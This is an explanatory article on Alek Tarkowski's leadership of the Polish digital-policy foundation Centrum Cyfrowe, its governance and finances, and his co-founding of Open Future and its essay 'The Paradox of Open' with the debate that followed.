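# Alek Tarkowski, Centrum Cyfrowe and the founding of Open Future

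## How Tarkowski built and led Centrum Cyfrowe, 2010 to 2020

Alek Tarkowski is a Polish sociologist and digital-policy strategist who led the Warsaw organisation Centrum Cyfrowe ("Digital Centre") for its first ten years. Its staff trained teachers and librarians, helped museums put their collections online and lobbied for changes to copyright law. By his own account, he left in 2020 and co-founded Open Future, a European think tank, with Paul Keller, an ally from earlier copyright campaigns.

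Tarkowski spent a decade at Centrum Cyfrowe persuading Polish ministries, schools and museums that the public should be free to use what it had paid for. When he moved to Open Future, he began rethinking that idea for Europe as a whole. He now writes on his autobiographical page, *About me*, that "it is high time to reimagine openness anew".

The idea belongs to the open movement, the groups that campaign for knowledge, culture, software and data that anyone may use, share and adapt. The journalist Richard Poynder (2013) links its growth to the web, whose core software the physics laboratory CERN released royalty-free in 1993. Citizens started most of these campaigns, and governments later took an interest, mainly in publicly funded research and data.

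Copyright reserves all rights to the rights holder by default, so a teacher who wants to put a photograph in a worksheet must ask first unless the law makes an exception. A Creative Commons licence is a standard public text that gives permission in advance, on stated conditions, while the author keeps the copyright. Creative Commons (2005), the American nonprofit that publishes the licences, summed this up as "some rights reserved". The conditions vary by licence. Poynder published an interview with Tarkowski under one that lets anyone copy it if they credit him, leave the text unaltered and make no commercial use of it. The Attribution licence (CC BY) requires only credit, so a teacher may also cut, translate or rewrite the work. When a community produces, shares and governs such resources together, as Wikipedia's editors do, they form a digital commons.

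Tarkowski heard about Creative Commons in 2003 from the American law scholar John Palfrey at an Oxford summer school. Some months later, he and a friend, Justyna Hofmokl, wrote to the organisation's headquarters and offered to start a Polish chapter. In March 2005 Creative Commons announced that the two would head the work of adapting its licences to Polish law, with Elżbieta Traple of the Jagiellonian University as legal lead. Tarkowski also co-founded Communia, a European association that defends the public domain (works that copyright no longer covers) and campaigns on copyright law.

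In 2008 Tarkowski joined the Board of Strategic Advisors to the Prime Minister of Poland, where he covered digital, knowledge and cultural policy. The OECD's *Alek Tarkowski* page and Open Future's *Alek Tarkowski* page both date the job to 2008 to 2011, but Open Future's page also places it before the founding of Centrum Cyfrowe in 2010. If those dates are right, the job began before the founding but continued for about a year afterwards, while Tarkowski was also running the advocacy group. According to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Alek Tarkowski* page, he then sat on an advisory body to the digitisation minister from 2011 to 2016, so he advised the government for most of the period from 2010 to 2020.

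### The foundings of 2010 and 2015

Centrum Cyfrowe began in 2010 as an autonomous unit of Projekt: Polska, a Warsaw foundation that promoted free markets, a free society and the rule of law, and whose mission included setting up think tanks. The unit had no legal personality of its own. Igor Ostrowski and Tarkowski founded it, according to its self-description on the OER World Map's *Who are we?* page. In its profile of Projekt: Polska, the European Liberal Forum also credits the foundation, which it says invited experts to join forces in creating the centre.

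The founders established the present foundation on 9 June 2015, and the Warsaw court registered it on 22 October. According to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Report on the activity for the year 2015* (2018), they thought the unit's growing activity, profile and brand called for a separate legal entity. The foundation gives 2015 as its founding year, while biographies that credit Tarkowski with founding Centrum Cyfrowe in 2010 refer to the earlier unit.

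The list of founders also differs. Under the consolidated statute (Centrum Cyfrowe, 2023), Szymon Gutkowski, Ostrowski and Tarkowski each contributed 100 zloty. The parent, Projekt: Polska, contributed 62,000 zloty, more than 99 per cent of the founding fund. But the balance sheet in Centrum Cyfrowe's *Introduction to financial statements valid as at December 31, 2015* (2018) lists 62,100 of the 62,300 zloty as outstanding at the end of the year. The new foundation still had no employees, and its only recorded cost was a 34-zloty fee for a power of attorney.

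The separation took two more years. The team moved from Projekt: Polska at the start of 2017, and that autumn the foundation rented its own office on Chmielna Street. Its income was about 485,000 zloty in 2016, according to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Annual Report 2016* (2018). In 2020 it had an income of 2.58 million zloty and employed 14 people, according to its *Annual report 2020* (2022). These figures overstate the growth, because much of the work in 2016 still ran through Projekt: Polska. In 2020 EU grants supplied 31 per cent of income, other public grants 14 per cent and grants from elsewhere 42 per cent. Most of the rest came from selling services.

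### Open education

In its early years, Centrum Cyfrowe described itself as "a hybrid between a think tank and an activist organization". Its staff ran projects partly to have something to show officials. In its report on 2017, Centrum Cyfrowe (2018) stated its assumption that promoting open education policy requires good working examples.

In 2012 the Polish government launched Digital School, a programme that set aside 45 million zloty for digital textbooks for grades 4 to 6, under CC BY or a compatible licence. Tarkowski had advised on it from the beginning. Śliwowski (2012), of Creative Commons Poland, called it the country's first major government project to create open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may reuse and adapt.

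Tarkowski wanted the same principle to apply well beyond textbooks. At the end of 2012 an Open Public Resources Act was proposed in Poland, based on a concept that the prime minister's strategic advisers had drafted while Tarkowski was one of them. In the interview with Poynder, he argued for "a unified rule" covering as many publicly funded resources as possible, including cultural works. A reader objected that the state rarely pays for a whole film, and that private investors, who expect income from ticket sales, would not contribute if the film had to be free to all. The state would then have to pay the full cost, or the film would not be made. In the interview, Tarkowski had already reported two proposals for part-funded works, which were to exclude them or to apply the rule only above a threshold such as 50 per cent public funding. Either would meet much of the objection by narrowing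 the rule, and he expected any act that passed to be weaker than the draft.

Grant conditions proved an easier route to open licensing than a general law. In 2015 the Ministry of Infrastructure and Development began to require open licences in grant competitions worth more than 400 million zloty in total, according to a Centrum Cyfrowe article reposted by infojustice. In a mailing-list message, *Poland introduces new OER policies for EU-funded programs*, Tarkowski welcomed the rules as "big news" and added that his team was pressing the ministry to train grantees and build a repository. The repository was a sensible request, since teachers need to find the material before they can benefit from its licence.

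Official interest then cooled. In the 2016 report Centrum Cyfrowe wrote of "re-creating a relationship with the new public administration", and a year later it wrote of the government's minor interest in open education. Both reports also describe growing work abroad. Tarkowski's work was shifting towards Europe several years before he changed organisations. The cold reception in Warsaw may have contributed, but the copyright law he wanted to change was being negotiated in Brussels anyway.

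The Hewlett Foundation, an American funder, gave Centrum Cyfrowe $200,000 in October 2016 to build a network of advocacy coalitions in Central and Eastern Europe, according to its *Centrum Cyfrowe* (2016) grant page. It gave the same sum again in November 2018 and October 2020. In 2017 the network linked coalitions in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania, and a policy forum that June brought together 40 activists, experts and officials from 23 European countries. For that year, Centrum Cyfrowe reported workshops, webinars and contacts, but no change of national policy in the other three countries.

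Centrum Cyfrowe's showcase project in Poland was the Open Education Cooperative, which began in the second half of 2017. Teachers met over several weekends to write openly licensed teaching materials together, with the idea that they would learn digital and copyright skills by doing so. A version for librarians started in June 2019. Centrum Cyfrowe's *2019 annual report* (2022) puts the project's total value at 2.05 million zloty over three years, of which the EU paid 1.73 million through the Digital Poland programme. In 2020 about 350 people took the online course, and 45 trainers ran 135 local workshops. The foundation's *Open Education Cooperative* page counts 3,000 educators, teachers and librarians trained in the method by 2023. These figures measure attendance and don't show how many participants went on to use open materials in class.

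In April 2020, after the pandemic closed schools, Centrum Cyfrowe surveyed a representative sample of 984 primary school teachers and then interviewed some in depth. Most found remote teaching a major challenge. A second round that autumn, with more than 700 teachers, found that their digital skills had improved but their problems had not eased. Centrum Cyfrowe says the first report was the earliest large study of its kind in Poland. The whole study cost 54,500 zloty, far less than the library project.

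### Open culture

Many museums had scanned their collections, but few people knew what was in them or what they could lawfully do with the scans. In 2017 Centrum Cyfrowe set up an Open Culture Studio, where staff from four Warsaw institutions worked with designers and programmers to prototype digital tools. "Muselfie", from the National Museum, and "Paths of Wanderers", from the KARTA Centre, a history archive, were the two of the four prototypes that won a closing competition.

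Three years later the studio was doing much larger jobs. The Zachęta National Gallery of Art, which has no permanent display of its collection, took on Centrum Cyfrowe as technology partner for a project to digitise and publish its holdings between 2020 and 2023. The project was worth 7.4 million zloty across all the partners and had a grant from Digital Poland. A smaller project was a local-history website where residents of Sulejówek, a town outside Warsaw, could record memories and describe keepsakes. The culture ministry paid 47,200 zloty for it.

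The publicity work is harder to judge. In 2020 the EU's intellectual property office co-financed a campaign to teach people aged 13 to 25 about copyright, Creative Commons licences and the public domain, on a budget of about 200,000 zloty. The team had planned to run it at music festivals, but lockdown ruled that out, so they used YouTubers, comedians and Instagram filters instead. Centrum Cyfrowe counted a reach of about 850,000 on Polish Facebook and 502 downloads of its infographics. It concluded that the campaign had improved young people's understanding of copyright, but reach figures don't measure understanding.

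### Copyright exceptions for schools

The longest campaign of these years concerned EU copyright law. The law had long allowed but not required countries to make an exception for teaching, meaning a rule that lets people use a work without the owner's permission. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a mandatory exception for digital teaching, but countries could choose not to apply it wherever suitable licences were on the market.

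In September 2016, the global federation of teachers' unions published the essay *Keep copyright out of the classroom* (Education International, 2016), which argues against narrow copyright exceptions for teaching. It argues that a broad exception frees teachers from thinking about copyright at all, while a narrow one makes small mistakes costly, and it cites Polish teachers whom photographers had sued over images in students' presentations. The essay also calls for the exception to extend beyond formal schooling to libraries, museums and associations. Centrum Cyfrowe made the same demand to Poland's culture ministry that year.

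Publishers answered that licences already met this need. They pointed to the Nordic countries, where schools pay for a broad collective licence that covers educational uses. Textbook publishers had an interest in this position because schools are their market, and a free exception could reduce their sales. *How a licence based copyright proved to be crisis proof* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023), a later defence of licensing from the book publishers' side, argues that earlier rounds of debate had already found ways to allow distance learning, some through licences and some through exceptions.

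The essay replies that most school systems are not as rich as the Nordic ones, and that companies also sell schools licences for uses the law already makes free. COMMUNIA added that schools would lose bargaining power, because the mere offer of a licence would remove the exception even if the school rejected the terms. A study by Teresa Nobre of ten licensing agreements, summarised in CREATe's *Study published on copyright licences for educational establishments* (2018), found that they placed undue burdens on schools. Nobre also writes for COMMUNIA, so this is evidence from one side, but the point about bargaining power follows from the wording of the proposal rather than from her study. The publishers' best point is that somebody has to pay for textbooks, but compensation, which the directive lets countries require, meets that need better than letting the offer of a licence cancel the exception.

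Centrum Cyfrowe ran its campaign within Communia, with the Dutch organisation Kennisland. In 2017 they collected 5,000 signatures, won the backing of 34 organisations, held an event in the European Parliament and surveyed teachers in five countries. The 2017 report lists no funder for this work. Parliament moved closer to their position when it approved a text under which only a signed agreement, not an offer, would displace the exception. Communia reported that the later compromise left out this change. The directive the EU adopted in April 2019 kept the option to prefer licences. It also kept the rules on platforms that Centrum Cyfrowe had called unacceptable because they would lead to filtering of users' uploads.

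National parliaments then had to write the directive into their own law. In October 2019 Centrum Cyfrowe brought 35 campaigners to Warsaw to prepare for this. Nobre (2026), in *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, counts 14 member states, including Poland, where the teaching exception applies even if licences are available. Seven others let licences override it entirely, and six let them override it only for certain materials. Polish teachers therefore have the rule that Tarkowski's organisation wanted, but the count does not show how much the organisation influenced the legislators. Nobre also relied on desk research, without systematic checks by national experts.

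By the time the directive passed, Centrum Cyfrowe had begun to work on issues beyond copyright. Through its Social Tech project, which started in 2019 with money from the state's National Liberty Institute, it paid outside experts to study how digital technologies were affecting Polish society. One of them, Jan Zygmuntowski, wrote on "data commons" as an alternative way of managing data. Tarkowski contributed a report on digital society in the first months of the pandemic. In 2019 the foundation and the Jagiellonian Club, a Polish think tank, also published a study of automated decision-making, in which they called for audits of algorithms and new rules for managing data.

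## The handover of 2021 and who has led Centrum Cyfrowe since

Tarkowski gave up the presidency of Centrum Cyfrowe at the start of 2021, and his colleagues Magdalena Biernat and Aleksandra Janus became co-directors with equal rank. He kept a formal tie as head of the Foundation Council (Rada Fundacji), which the foundation also calls the Oversight Board in English. The Council supervises the Management Board (Zarząd), the body that runs and represents a Polish foundation.

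In its announcement, *Changes in the leadership of our organisation*, Centrum Cyfrowe said it no longer wanted to rely only on what particular individuals could do, and argued that to grow, any organisation needs to share power and pass it on. Until then a president had headed a three-person Board. The foundation needed new leadership in any case because Tarkowski had already begun work at Open Future, but it could have appointed another president.

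Both successors already worked at the foundation. Biernat, an IT project leader, had been managing director since 2017, and Janus headed the Open Culture Studio. Biernat committed to building a new policy and advocacy team, while Janus took on the new strategy and relations with the Council. The foundation said that its finances were stable and that it had ended 2020 with its largest team and budget to date, although the pandemic was the hardest period it had known.

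Maria (Maja) Drabczyk, a sociologist who had previously handled foreign cooperation at Poland's National Film Archive – Audiovisual Institute, began leading the advocacy team in September 2021. She joined the Management Board about a year after the handover, and Centrum Cyfrowe presented her appointment as another step towards "collective management".

The co-directors also introduced a structured feedback process that let staff comment on the Board's work. Biernat had earlier started a transparent pay policy with Tarkowski, so some of the organisation's internal openness predates the handover.

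### From two directors to one president

Centrum Cyfrowe's *2023 will bring some changes* reported that Biernat left at the end of 2022 for a job at the United Nations and joined the Council. Janus became sole director. Aleksandra Czetwertyńska, who led the open education team, was to join Janus and Drabczyk on the Board, so that culture, education and policy would each have a seat. The foundation described the changes as further democratisation, although they also reduced the number of directors from two to one.

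The arrangement lasted less than a year. Centrum Cyfrowe's activity report for 2022 (*Sprawozdanie z działalności fundacji*) lists Drabczyk as president and Czetwertyńska as the only other Board member. The Board signed it on 20 December 2023, after Janus had left. The 2023 report, signed on 19 December 2024, lists only Drabczyk.

The reports don't give departure dates, but the dates can be narrowed down. On 28 June and 15 December 2023, the founders passed resolutions on appointing the Board. Janus probably left around the June resolution, because the reports take Board members' names from the court register, and a December change is unlikely to have been entered there within five days. Czetwertyńska left the Board within twelve months of signing the 2022 report. The reports give no reason for either departure.

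Drabczyk was still in charge in August 2026, when Centrum Cyfrowe's profile of her, *Maria (Maja) Drabczyk*, listed her as Chair of the Board and head of policy and advocacy. Her title doesn't show whether anyone has joined her on the Board, because a sole member is automatically its president.

The foundation has partly met its aims of 2021. It has outlasted the departure of its founder and three later Board members, which suggests that it did become less dependent on particular people. But by the end of 2024, one person ran both the organisation and its policy work, replacing the shared leadership it had adopted to reduce that dependence.

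### What the Foundation Council can do

Under Centrum Cyfrowe's original statute of 2015, an Assembly of Founders appointed and dismissed the Management Board, approved the accounts and could amend the statute, in each case by a two-thirds majority. A separate Scientific Council only gave advice. Tarkowski was the sole member of the first Board, and founders lost their place in the Assembly while serving on the Board, so he had no vote on his own performance.

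The founders were still approving the accounts in 2022 and appointing the Board in 2023, so the strongest formal powers seem to have stayed with the Assembly when Tarkowski became head of the Council in 2021. He would have regained his own seat in the Assembly once he left the Board.

In 2023 the founders gave those powers to the Council. The amended statute is an annex to their resolution 5/2023. The foundation dates a resolution with that number to 15 December in its activity report but describes it as an appointment to the Board, so the exact date of the change is uncertain.

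Under Centrum Cyfrowe's 2023 statute, the Council sets the foundation's main directions and supervises its finances. It approves the annual reports and accounts, and votes on whether to endorse the Board's conduct for the year. It decides how many people sit on the Board, from one to five. It appoints them for five years and may dismiss them at any time. It can merge the foundation with another, and it can amend the statute after considering the Board's views. If a Board vote is tied, the Council decides.

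A founder who chairs the Council has considerable influence without running the organisation day to day. The Council has three to six members with one vote each, and the chair breaks ties. If a Council of four split evenly, the chair's side could replace the Board or rewrite the statute, because both now require only a simple majority. The chair can also call a meeting whenever they choose.

It would also be hard to remove a chair from the Council altogether, because all the other members must agree and have a serious reason to expel someone. The statute sets no limit on how long members serve. They elect the chair and fill vacancies themselves, and nobody outside the Council chooses members now that the founders have given up their powers of appointment.

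Nobody can sit on the Council while serving on the Board or working for the foundation as an employee, and a Council member who takes either kind of post is suspended from the Council for the duration. Tarkowski therefore could not return to paid employment there and supervise the foundation at the same time. The Board keeps control of the budget. It must show the Council a draft within three months of the start of the year, but it need not accept the changes the Council requests. The Council can dismiss the Board, however, so the Board would be reluctant to ignore those requests.

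The rules on conflicts of interest matter more than usual because Tarkowski also works for Open Future, a think tank in the same field. The foundation may not lend money to Council members or pay above-market prices to organisations in which they take part. It could still hire Open Future on ordinary terms. The rules also don't cover the subtler conflict that would arise if both organisations applied to the same funder.

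The 2023 statute also made collective management easier. The president could previously sign for the foundation alone, but a Board of several people now needs two signatures and doesn't have to have a president. Neither change has any effect when the Board has only one member, who signs alone. The Council is therefore the main internal check on Drabczyk, so its membership matters more.

The latest evidence that Tarkowski chairs the Council is from the end of 2022, when the foundation named him as chair in its notice about Biernat. In the April 2024 version of *About me*, Tarkowski wrote that he was "on the Council of Centrum Cyfrowe" but did not mention chairing it. He may have passed the role on, perhaps when the founders passed a resolution about the Council in May 2023, or he may have kept the description short. The statute requires at least three members, but Biernat is the only other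 one the foundation named in its leadership announcements.

### Income, losses and staff

The foundation's income was higher in 2022 than in Tarkowski's last year as president, and then it fell sharply.

| Year | Income (million zloty) | Costs (million zloty) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.58 | – | 14 |
| 2022 | 3.00 | 3.37 | 13 |
| 2023 | 2.38 | 2.49 | 8 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 1.32 | 1.38 | – |

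The estimate for 2024 is based on percentage changes in *"Centrum Cyfrowe" (Poland)*, a company profile in the commercial database EMIS. Total operating revenue fell by 44.59 per cent from 2023, which would put the foundation's 2024 income at about 1.32 million zloty. The percentage change in the net result implies a loss of about 57,000 zloty. That loss almost exactly matches the change in equity (assets minus liabilities) that EMIS also reports, so the estimate is probably close.

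The foundation's costs exceeded its income by more than 360,000 zloty in 2022 and by about 105,000 in 2023. At the end of 2022 its liabilities were 387,000 zloty greater than its assets. Almost all of that gap came from the year's loss, so the foundation must have started 2022 with its assets and liabilities nearly equal. By the end of 2023 the gap had grown to 492,000 zloty, and the foundation had 322.54 zloty in the bank, down from about 116,700 euros and 37,000 zloty a year earlier. Grants that arrive after the work is done could explain part of this, but the gap was still large for an organisation of its size.

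It had begun to cut costs by then. Total pay for employees fell from 1.12 million to 0.96 million zloty between 2022 and 2023. Payments to people on freelance contracts fell much faster, from 381,000 to 132,000. Administrative costs, which include rent, halved.

A more obvious cause of the later fall in income is the end of Otwarta Zachęta ("Open Zachęta"), the large project to digitise the Zachęta gallery's collection. It ended in September 2023, so 2024 was the first full year without it. The figures don't support blaming the change of leader, since income in the second year after the handover was about 16 per cent higher than in 2020.

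The end of that project can't explain the loss in 2022, when the work was still under way, and it doesn't fully explain the loss in 2023. The foundation's commercial activity, such as selling services, went from a profit of 59,000 zloty in 2022 to a loss of 69,000 in 2023, because its costs rose by more than half while its revenue barely changed. This loss makes up about two-thirds of the overall shortfall for 2023, which suggests that pricing or cost control contributed, as well as the loss of a big grant.

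There is no sign that the foundation misused the project's money. State inspectors visited in August 2023 and asked for evidence that certain staff had mainly done substantive project work. They accepted the foundation's explanation and raised no other objection to its part of the project.

Centrum Cyfrowe lists financial statements for every year up to 2025, but no activity report for any year after 2023. The activity reports cover its projects, contracts and resolutions, so outsiders now have a harder time following its decisions than its finances.

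### Work under Drabczyk

Copyright remains at the centre of the foundation's work, but the main beneficiaries have shifted from schools towards researchers and libraries. In 2022 the foundation became the Polish coordinator of Knowledge Rights 21, a European programme that library organisations helped to set up. The programme seeks changes in law and practice that would widen access to knowledge. In 2023 the foundation added open science to its three existing areas of culture, education and advocacy.

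One strand of the foundation's work concerns e-book lending. A library can lend a printed book it owns, but whether it can lend an e-book usually depends on the terms of a licence. The foundation studied how European libraries lend digital copies securely, then began a pilot with the Jagiellonian University to recommend how Polish libraries could do the same. The company database Compabase, which reposts the foundation's news, carried the announcement in July 2026.

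The other strand concerns copyright exceptions for research. In June 2023 the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions agreed to pay 97,785 euros for a Europe-wide study of how these exceptions work. *Barriers to Research* (2026), a report by the foundation and the Jagiellonian University's Future Law Lab, found that fragmented and inconsistent national rules often hinder researchers. The foundation had similarly surveyed teachers for its schools campaign.

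The foundation has also returned to the law behind that campaign, the 2019 copyright directive. When the European Commission consulted on the directive, the foundation focused on its effects on science, heritage institutions and open-source AI.

Centrum Cyfrowe still works with museums and archives, but on a smaller scale than in Otwarta Zachęta. Its biggest new grant of 2022 was 231,531 euros from the EU for Recharge, a three-year project in which heritage institutions work with the communities they serve to find new sources of income. Drabczyk's recent publications include a guide to intellectual property for Polish museums and a survey of heritage organisations in Central and Eastern Europe. She was also due to speak at a session on open heritage co-chaired by Creative Commons and Centrum Cyfrowe, according to her Eventyay speaker profile.

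The foundation also trains museum and library staff for a fee, and in 2023 it started a series called TikTok Masterclass. TikTok donated 10,000 dollars that December for the Open Culture Studio's educational work. The sum is small, but the foundation lobbies on the copyright directive, and TikTok has a stake in that law because it sets rules for online platforms.

In autumn 2022, the foundation began developing nine sets of open educational materials to help Polish and Ukrainian teachers in Poland teach classes where Polish children and children from Ukraine learn together. An American foundation contributed 22,000 dollars and a Polish one 22,000 zloty, which together were a small fraction of the budget of the earlier Open Education Cooperative.

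Drabczyk is vice president of COMMUNIA, which Tarkowski co-founded, and sits on the digital ministry's working group on AI (GRAI). The seat gives the foundation direct access to officials who work on AI. Tarkowski had similar access to government when he advised the digitisation minister between 2011 and 2016. The foundation's work on AI so far looks like an extension of its copyright work, since the publications Drabczyk lists are about museums, heritage organisations and researchers.

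## The founding of Open Future and the essay "The Paradox of Open"

In 2020, before the handover at Centrum Cyfrowe, Tarkowski and Paul Keller founded Open Future as a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation. They launched it publicly on 5 March 2021. In its launch press release, Open Future (2021) called itself a think tank for the open movement. It planned to strengthen European campaigns for open access to knowledge and culture, and to look for policy opportunities beyond the plans of the European Commission then in office. Arcadia, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, gave it a four-year grant of about €1 million.

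Keller works mainly on copyright policy and is president of COMMUNIA. At Open Future he became Director of Policy, and Tarkowski became Director of Strategy.

Keller's work has often been technical. In late 2021 he and Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, proposed a public register of works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. Parliament approved a pilot project a year later, according to Open Future's *Annual report 2022* (2023), and Open Future now leads the group building a prototype. In April 2025 Keller also became an editor of a draft internet standard that would let rights holders signal whether AI developers may train on their work. Keller and Tarkowski don't divide their work strictly by job title, though, and they write about the organisation's basic ideas together.

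### Boards and funders

Keller and Tarkowski are the only members of the executive board. The law professor Martin Senftleben, as chair, and the lawyer Renata Avila supervise them, according to Open Future's *Transparency* page. The organisation hired a full-time Director of Research in 2022, and by 2024 three co-directors led a team of five.

In 2024 Open Future published a study it had commissioned from Senftleben and a colleague, Kacper Szkalej, on share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. The commission would have given Senftleben a reason to supervise Open Future less strictly if he was on its supervisory board at the time, but the *Transparency* page doesn't give the date he joined.

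Open Future's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) names two funders for the first year, Arcadia and George Soros's grant-making network, the Open Society Foundations. Arcadia supplied 70 per cent of the budget. If it paid €250,000 in 2021, as it did in 2024, the whole budget was around €360,000. Spending reached €451,000 in 2023 and kept rising, according to Open Future's *Annual report 2024* (2025) and *Annual report 2025* (2026).

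| Thousand euros | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses | 573 | 622 |
| Income | 573 | 630 |
| of which Arcadia | 250 | 0 |
| of which EU projects | 156 | 285 |
| of which Open Society Foundations | 21 | 125 |
| of which other sources | 145 | 220 |

The Arcadia grant ended in 2024, and Open Future says it filled the gap by diversifying. But EU projects supplied 45 per cent of its income in 2025, almost exactly the share of its costs that Arcadia had covered the year before. Arcadia's money supported the whole organisation, while the EU pays for two particular projects, one of them the copyright register. Open Future also lobbies the EU, so the funding gives it more to lose by antagonising the Commission, though that doesn't mean the Commission is buying its agreement.

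In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business contributed a smaller sum, €45,000, towards workshops on how rights holders could opt out of AI training. Rights holders and public-interest groups also attended. The discussions fed into a policy brief, and Open Future reports that the Commission picked up parts of the analysis. This raises a similar problem, because the companies helped pay for a process that influenced the rules they would have to follow. Open Future names the companies in its annual report, but the list of funders on its *Transparency* page omits them and some other small contributors.

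Open Future budgeted €730,000 for 2026 and had secured €544,000 of that by the start of the year. Much of the new money comes from AI Collaborative, which gave it €480,000 to study how investment decisions shape AI in the EU.

### The argument of the essay

On launch day, Keller and Tarkowski (2021) published *The Paradox of Open*, in which they looked back on almost 20 years in the open movement. Their argument in the full text, which is on Open Future's site, has six steps.

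1. In the early 2000s the movement expected free access to knowledge to bring justice and equality as well as freedom. Yochai Benkler's book *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) supplied the theory of "commons-based peer production", in which many people make something together and share the result.
2. This happened only in places. Openness took hold where many people built one common resource, such as Wikipedia, or where outside incentives or rules pushed institutions to open up, as with publicly funded research.
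3. Meanwhile a few commercial platforms came to host most cultural sharing. They made it easy to share inside their own walls and harder to leave. Instagram restricted links, for example, and Facebook warned users who were about to go to another site.
4. Free licences do little inside these platforms. The terms of service already settle what users may do, and a built-in tool for remixing a video helps them more than a legal permission does. Licences still matter where institutions copy from one another, as when a textbook publisher takes material from an open repository.
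5. Anyone may use an open resource for any purpose. Where a few companies dominate, open resources will therefore mostly add to the power of those best equipped to exploit them. This makes openness "both a challenge to and an enabler of concentrations of power".
6. Releasing material should no longer be enough. "Open" should mean managing a resource so that the public gains as much as possible while avoiding harm, including harm to privacy. Campaigners should work with other digital movements, and Europe should build public alternatives to the platforms.

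The first four steps are mostly observations about what happened to the web. The fifth is an inference, and "The Paradox of Open" gives no figures on who gains from open resources. The fifth step also conflates two claims. It is hard to deny that a large company gets more out of a free resource than a small user does, but it doesn't follow that the free resource widens the gap between them.

Suppose a company and a student each need a million photographs. If the photographs are free, the company will probably make far more money from them. If they cost a euro each, the company buys them and the student goes without. So the company can profit more than the student from openness and still have a smaller advantage than it would if everyone had to pay. How much openness helps the smaller user depends largely on what that user lacks. Free photographs do much less for a student without a computer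 that can process them.

The proposed remedy also assumes that somebody can block harmful uses without losing too many good ones. Keller and Tarkowski say that the paradox "can be solved here, in Europe". They point to Europe's values, public institutions and new ideas about governing data, but they don't explain how a public alternative would win users away from the platforms.

### The critics

Open Future asked others in the movement to respond to "The Paradox of Open" and launched a collection of eight essays at an online event on 30 November 2022. Open Future (2022) reports that two of the speakers, James Boyle and Derek Slater, criticised the original essay.

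Boyle, a law professor at Duke University who sat on the founding board of Creative Commons, is a friend of both authors. He opens *Misunderestimating openness* with parodies. In one, the founders of a "free speech movement" discover that rich people own the presses and that hateful people can speak freely. They denounce their naive past and announce "Speech 2.0", which will aim for "free-ish" speech that has the good without the bad. Boyle is arguing that people who choose openness can't keep only the results they like.

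Boyle accepts that the powerful make more use of open resources than the powerless, but he doubts that they would have less of an advantage if everything were proprietary. He also suspects a bias he calls "cognitive agoraphobia", a habit of seeing the dangers of open systems clearly while underrating their benefits. He would tackle the platforms through competition law, privacy regulation and rules that make services work with one another. Other movements already campaign for these things, and he thinks merging their causes with the open movement would distort them all.

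Boyle accepts much of the essay. He agrees that free licences play little role inside the platforms, and that campaigners should always ask how rules will work in an unequal society. His comparison exposes the weak point in the essay's claim about who gains, and the essay doesn't answer it. The comparison is less effective against the remedy. Keller and Tarkowski wanted conditions on some uses of open resources and never proposed a return to closed content, and a choice between open and proprietary leaves that option out.

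Boyle is most clearly right to dispute the essay's claim that "the copyright wars are almost over". He answers that the EU's requirement for platforms to filter uploads makes it expensive for new companies to enter the market, which protects the very platforms that worry its authors. Slater, in *The evolving shape of "The Copyright Wars"*, adds that news publishers have found new ways to secure old privileges. Under Australia's bargaining code, Google and Facebook paid News Corp and other big publishers for news content, while smaller publishers did less well. Slater isn't a neutral witness, because he worked on public policy at Google until 2022 and Google was one of the code's main targets. But EU countries were still writing the 2019 copyright directive into national law when he wrote, and copyright has remained one of Open Future's main areas of work.

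In *Beyond the fetish of open*, Balázs Bodó of the University of Amsterdam disputes Keller and Tarkowski's aim of repairing openness so that it can guide a movement again. He doubts that openness was ever a goal and treats it as a tool, which people should use only where it gets them what they want. He notes that the early internet was playful and cooperative as well as open, but that its openness may not have caused the playfulness and cooperation.

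Bodó also gives a fuller version of the claim about who gains. Campaigners assumed that a digital commons needed no limits on use because digital files don't run out, but users differ enormously in expertise, money and computing power. He argues that free pictures helped countless bloggers, but that Google and other large companies gained far more by training AI on the same material than all those bloggers combined. He gives no figures for either group. If he is right, the benefits are lopsided, but he hasn't shown that paid access would have made them less so.

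Bodó's main example is web3, a set of projects for a decentralised internet built on blockchains. Its developers used open software, along with digital tokens that defined who belonged to a community, who could vote and who earned rewards. Bodó says the result was fraud and exploitation, because the tokens turned membership and contributions into things to speculate on. The example supports his view that openness isn't enough. It also gives reason to doubt that membership rules will fix the problem, because web3 already had many of them.

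In *How openness becomes exclusionary*, Leonhard Dobusch, who teaches business at the University of Innsbruck, examines who gets to build the commons. He starts from the fact that a project "anyone can edit" can still have very few kinds of editor. In a 2017 survey of 5,500 open source developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, 95 per cent were men and 3 per cent were women.

Dobusch traces such gaps partly to the wider society. Women do more unpaid care work, for example, and so have less time to edit an encyclopedia. But open projects also create gaps themselves. If nobody has the authority to remove a member who harasses others, the people he harasses leave. The habits of the first members then become fixed, and a community that relies on volunteers to select themselves has few ways to recruit anyone different. In the GitHub survey, 68 per cent of women and 73 per cent of men were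 very interested in contributing again, but only 45 per cent of women thought it very likely that they would, against 61 per cent of men. Something besides lack of interest seems to be holding women back, but these figures don't show whether it is lack of time or bad treatment.

### The argument over gatekeepers

Jan Zygmuntowski, who had studied data commons for Centrum Cyfrowe and then become Open Future's first fellow, answered Boyle in January 2023. *Gatekeepers of open* (Zygmuntowski, 2023) accuses Boyle of "open absolutism" and of offering a false choice between openness and a world of censorship and proprietary information. It borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a tolerant society can't tolerate people who would destroy tolerance. Zygmuntowski argues that an open commons similarly has to shut out anyone who would fence it off for private gain.

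Zygmuntowski takes his model from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. Successful communities set boundaries, watch how people use the resource and punish abuse. Zygmuntowski would do the same with health data. Democratic institutions would review each request for access and make sure that the gains were shared.

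Health data supports Zygmuntowski's argument well because unrestricted release could hurt patients. The argument is weaker for a novel that is out of copyright, where a gatekeeper would mostly get in the way of readers. A company that copies a digital file also leaves the original in place, unlike a fisherman who empties a lake. Zygmuntowski replies that people stop contributing when they see others profit from their work. That may be true, and it would justify some restrictions, but he cites Google's use of the open source Android system without measuring any fall in contributions.

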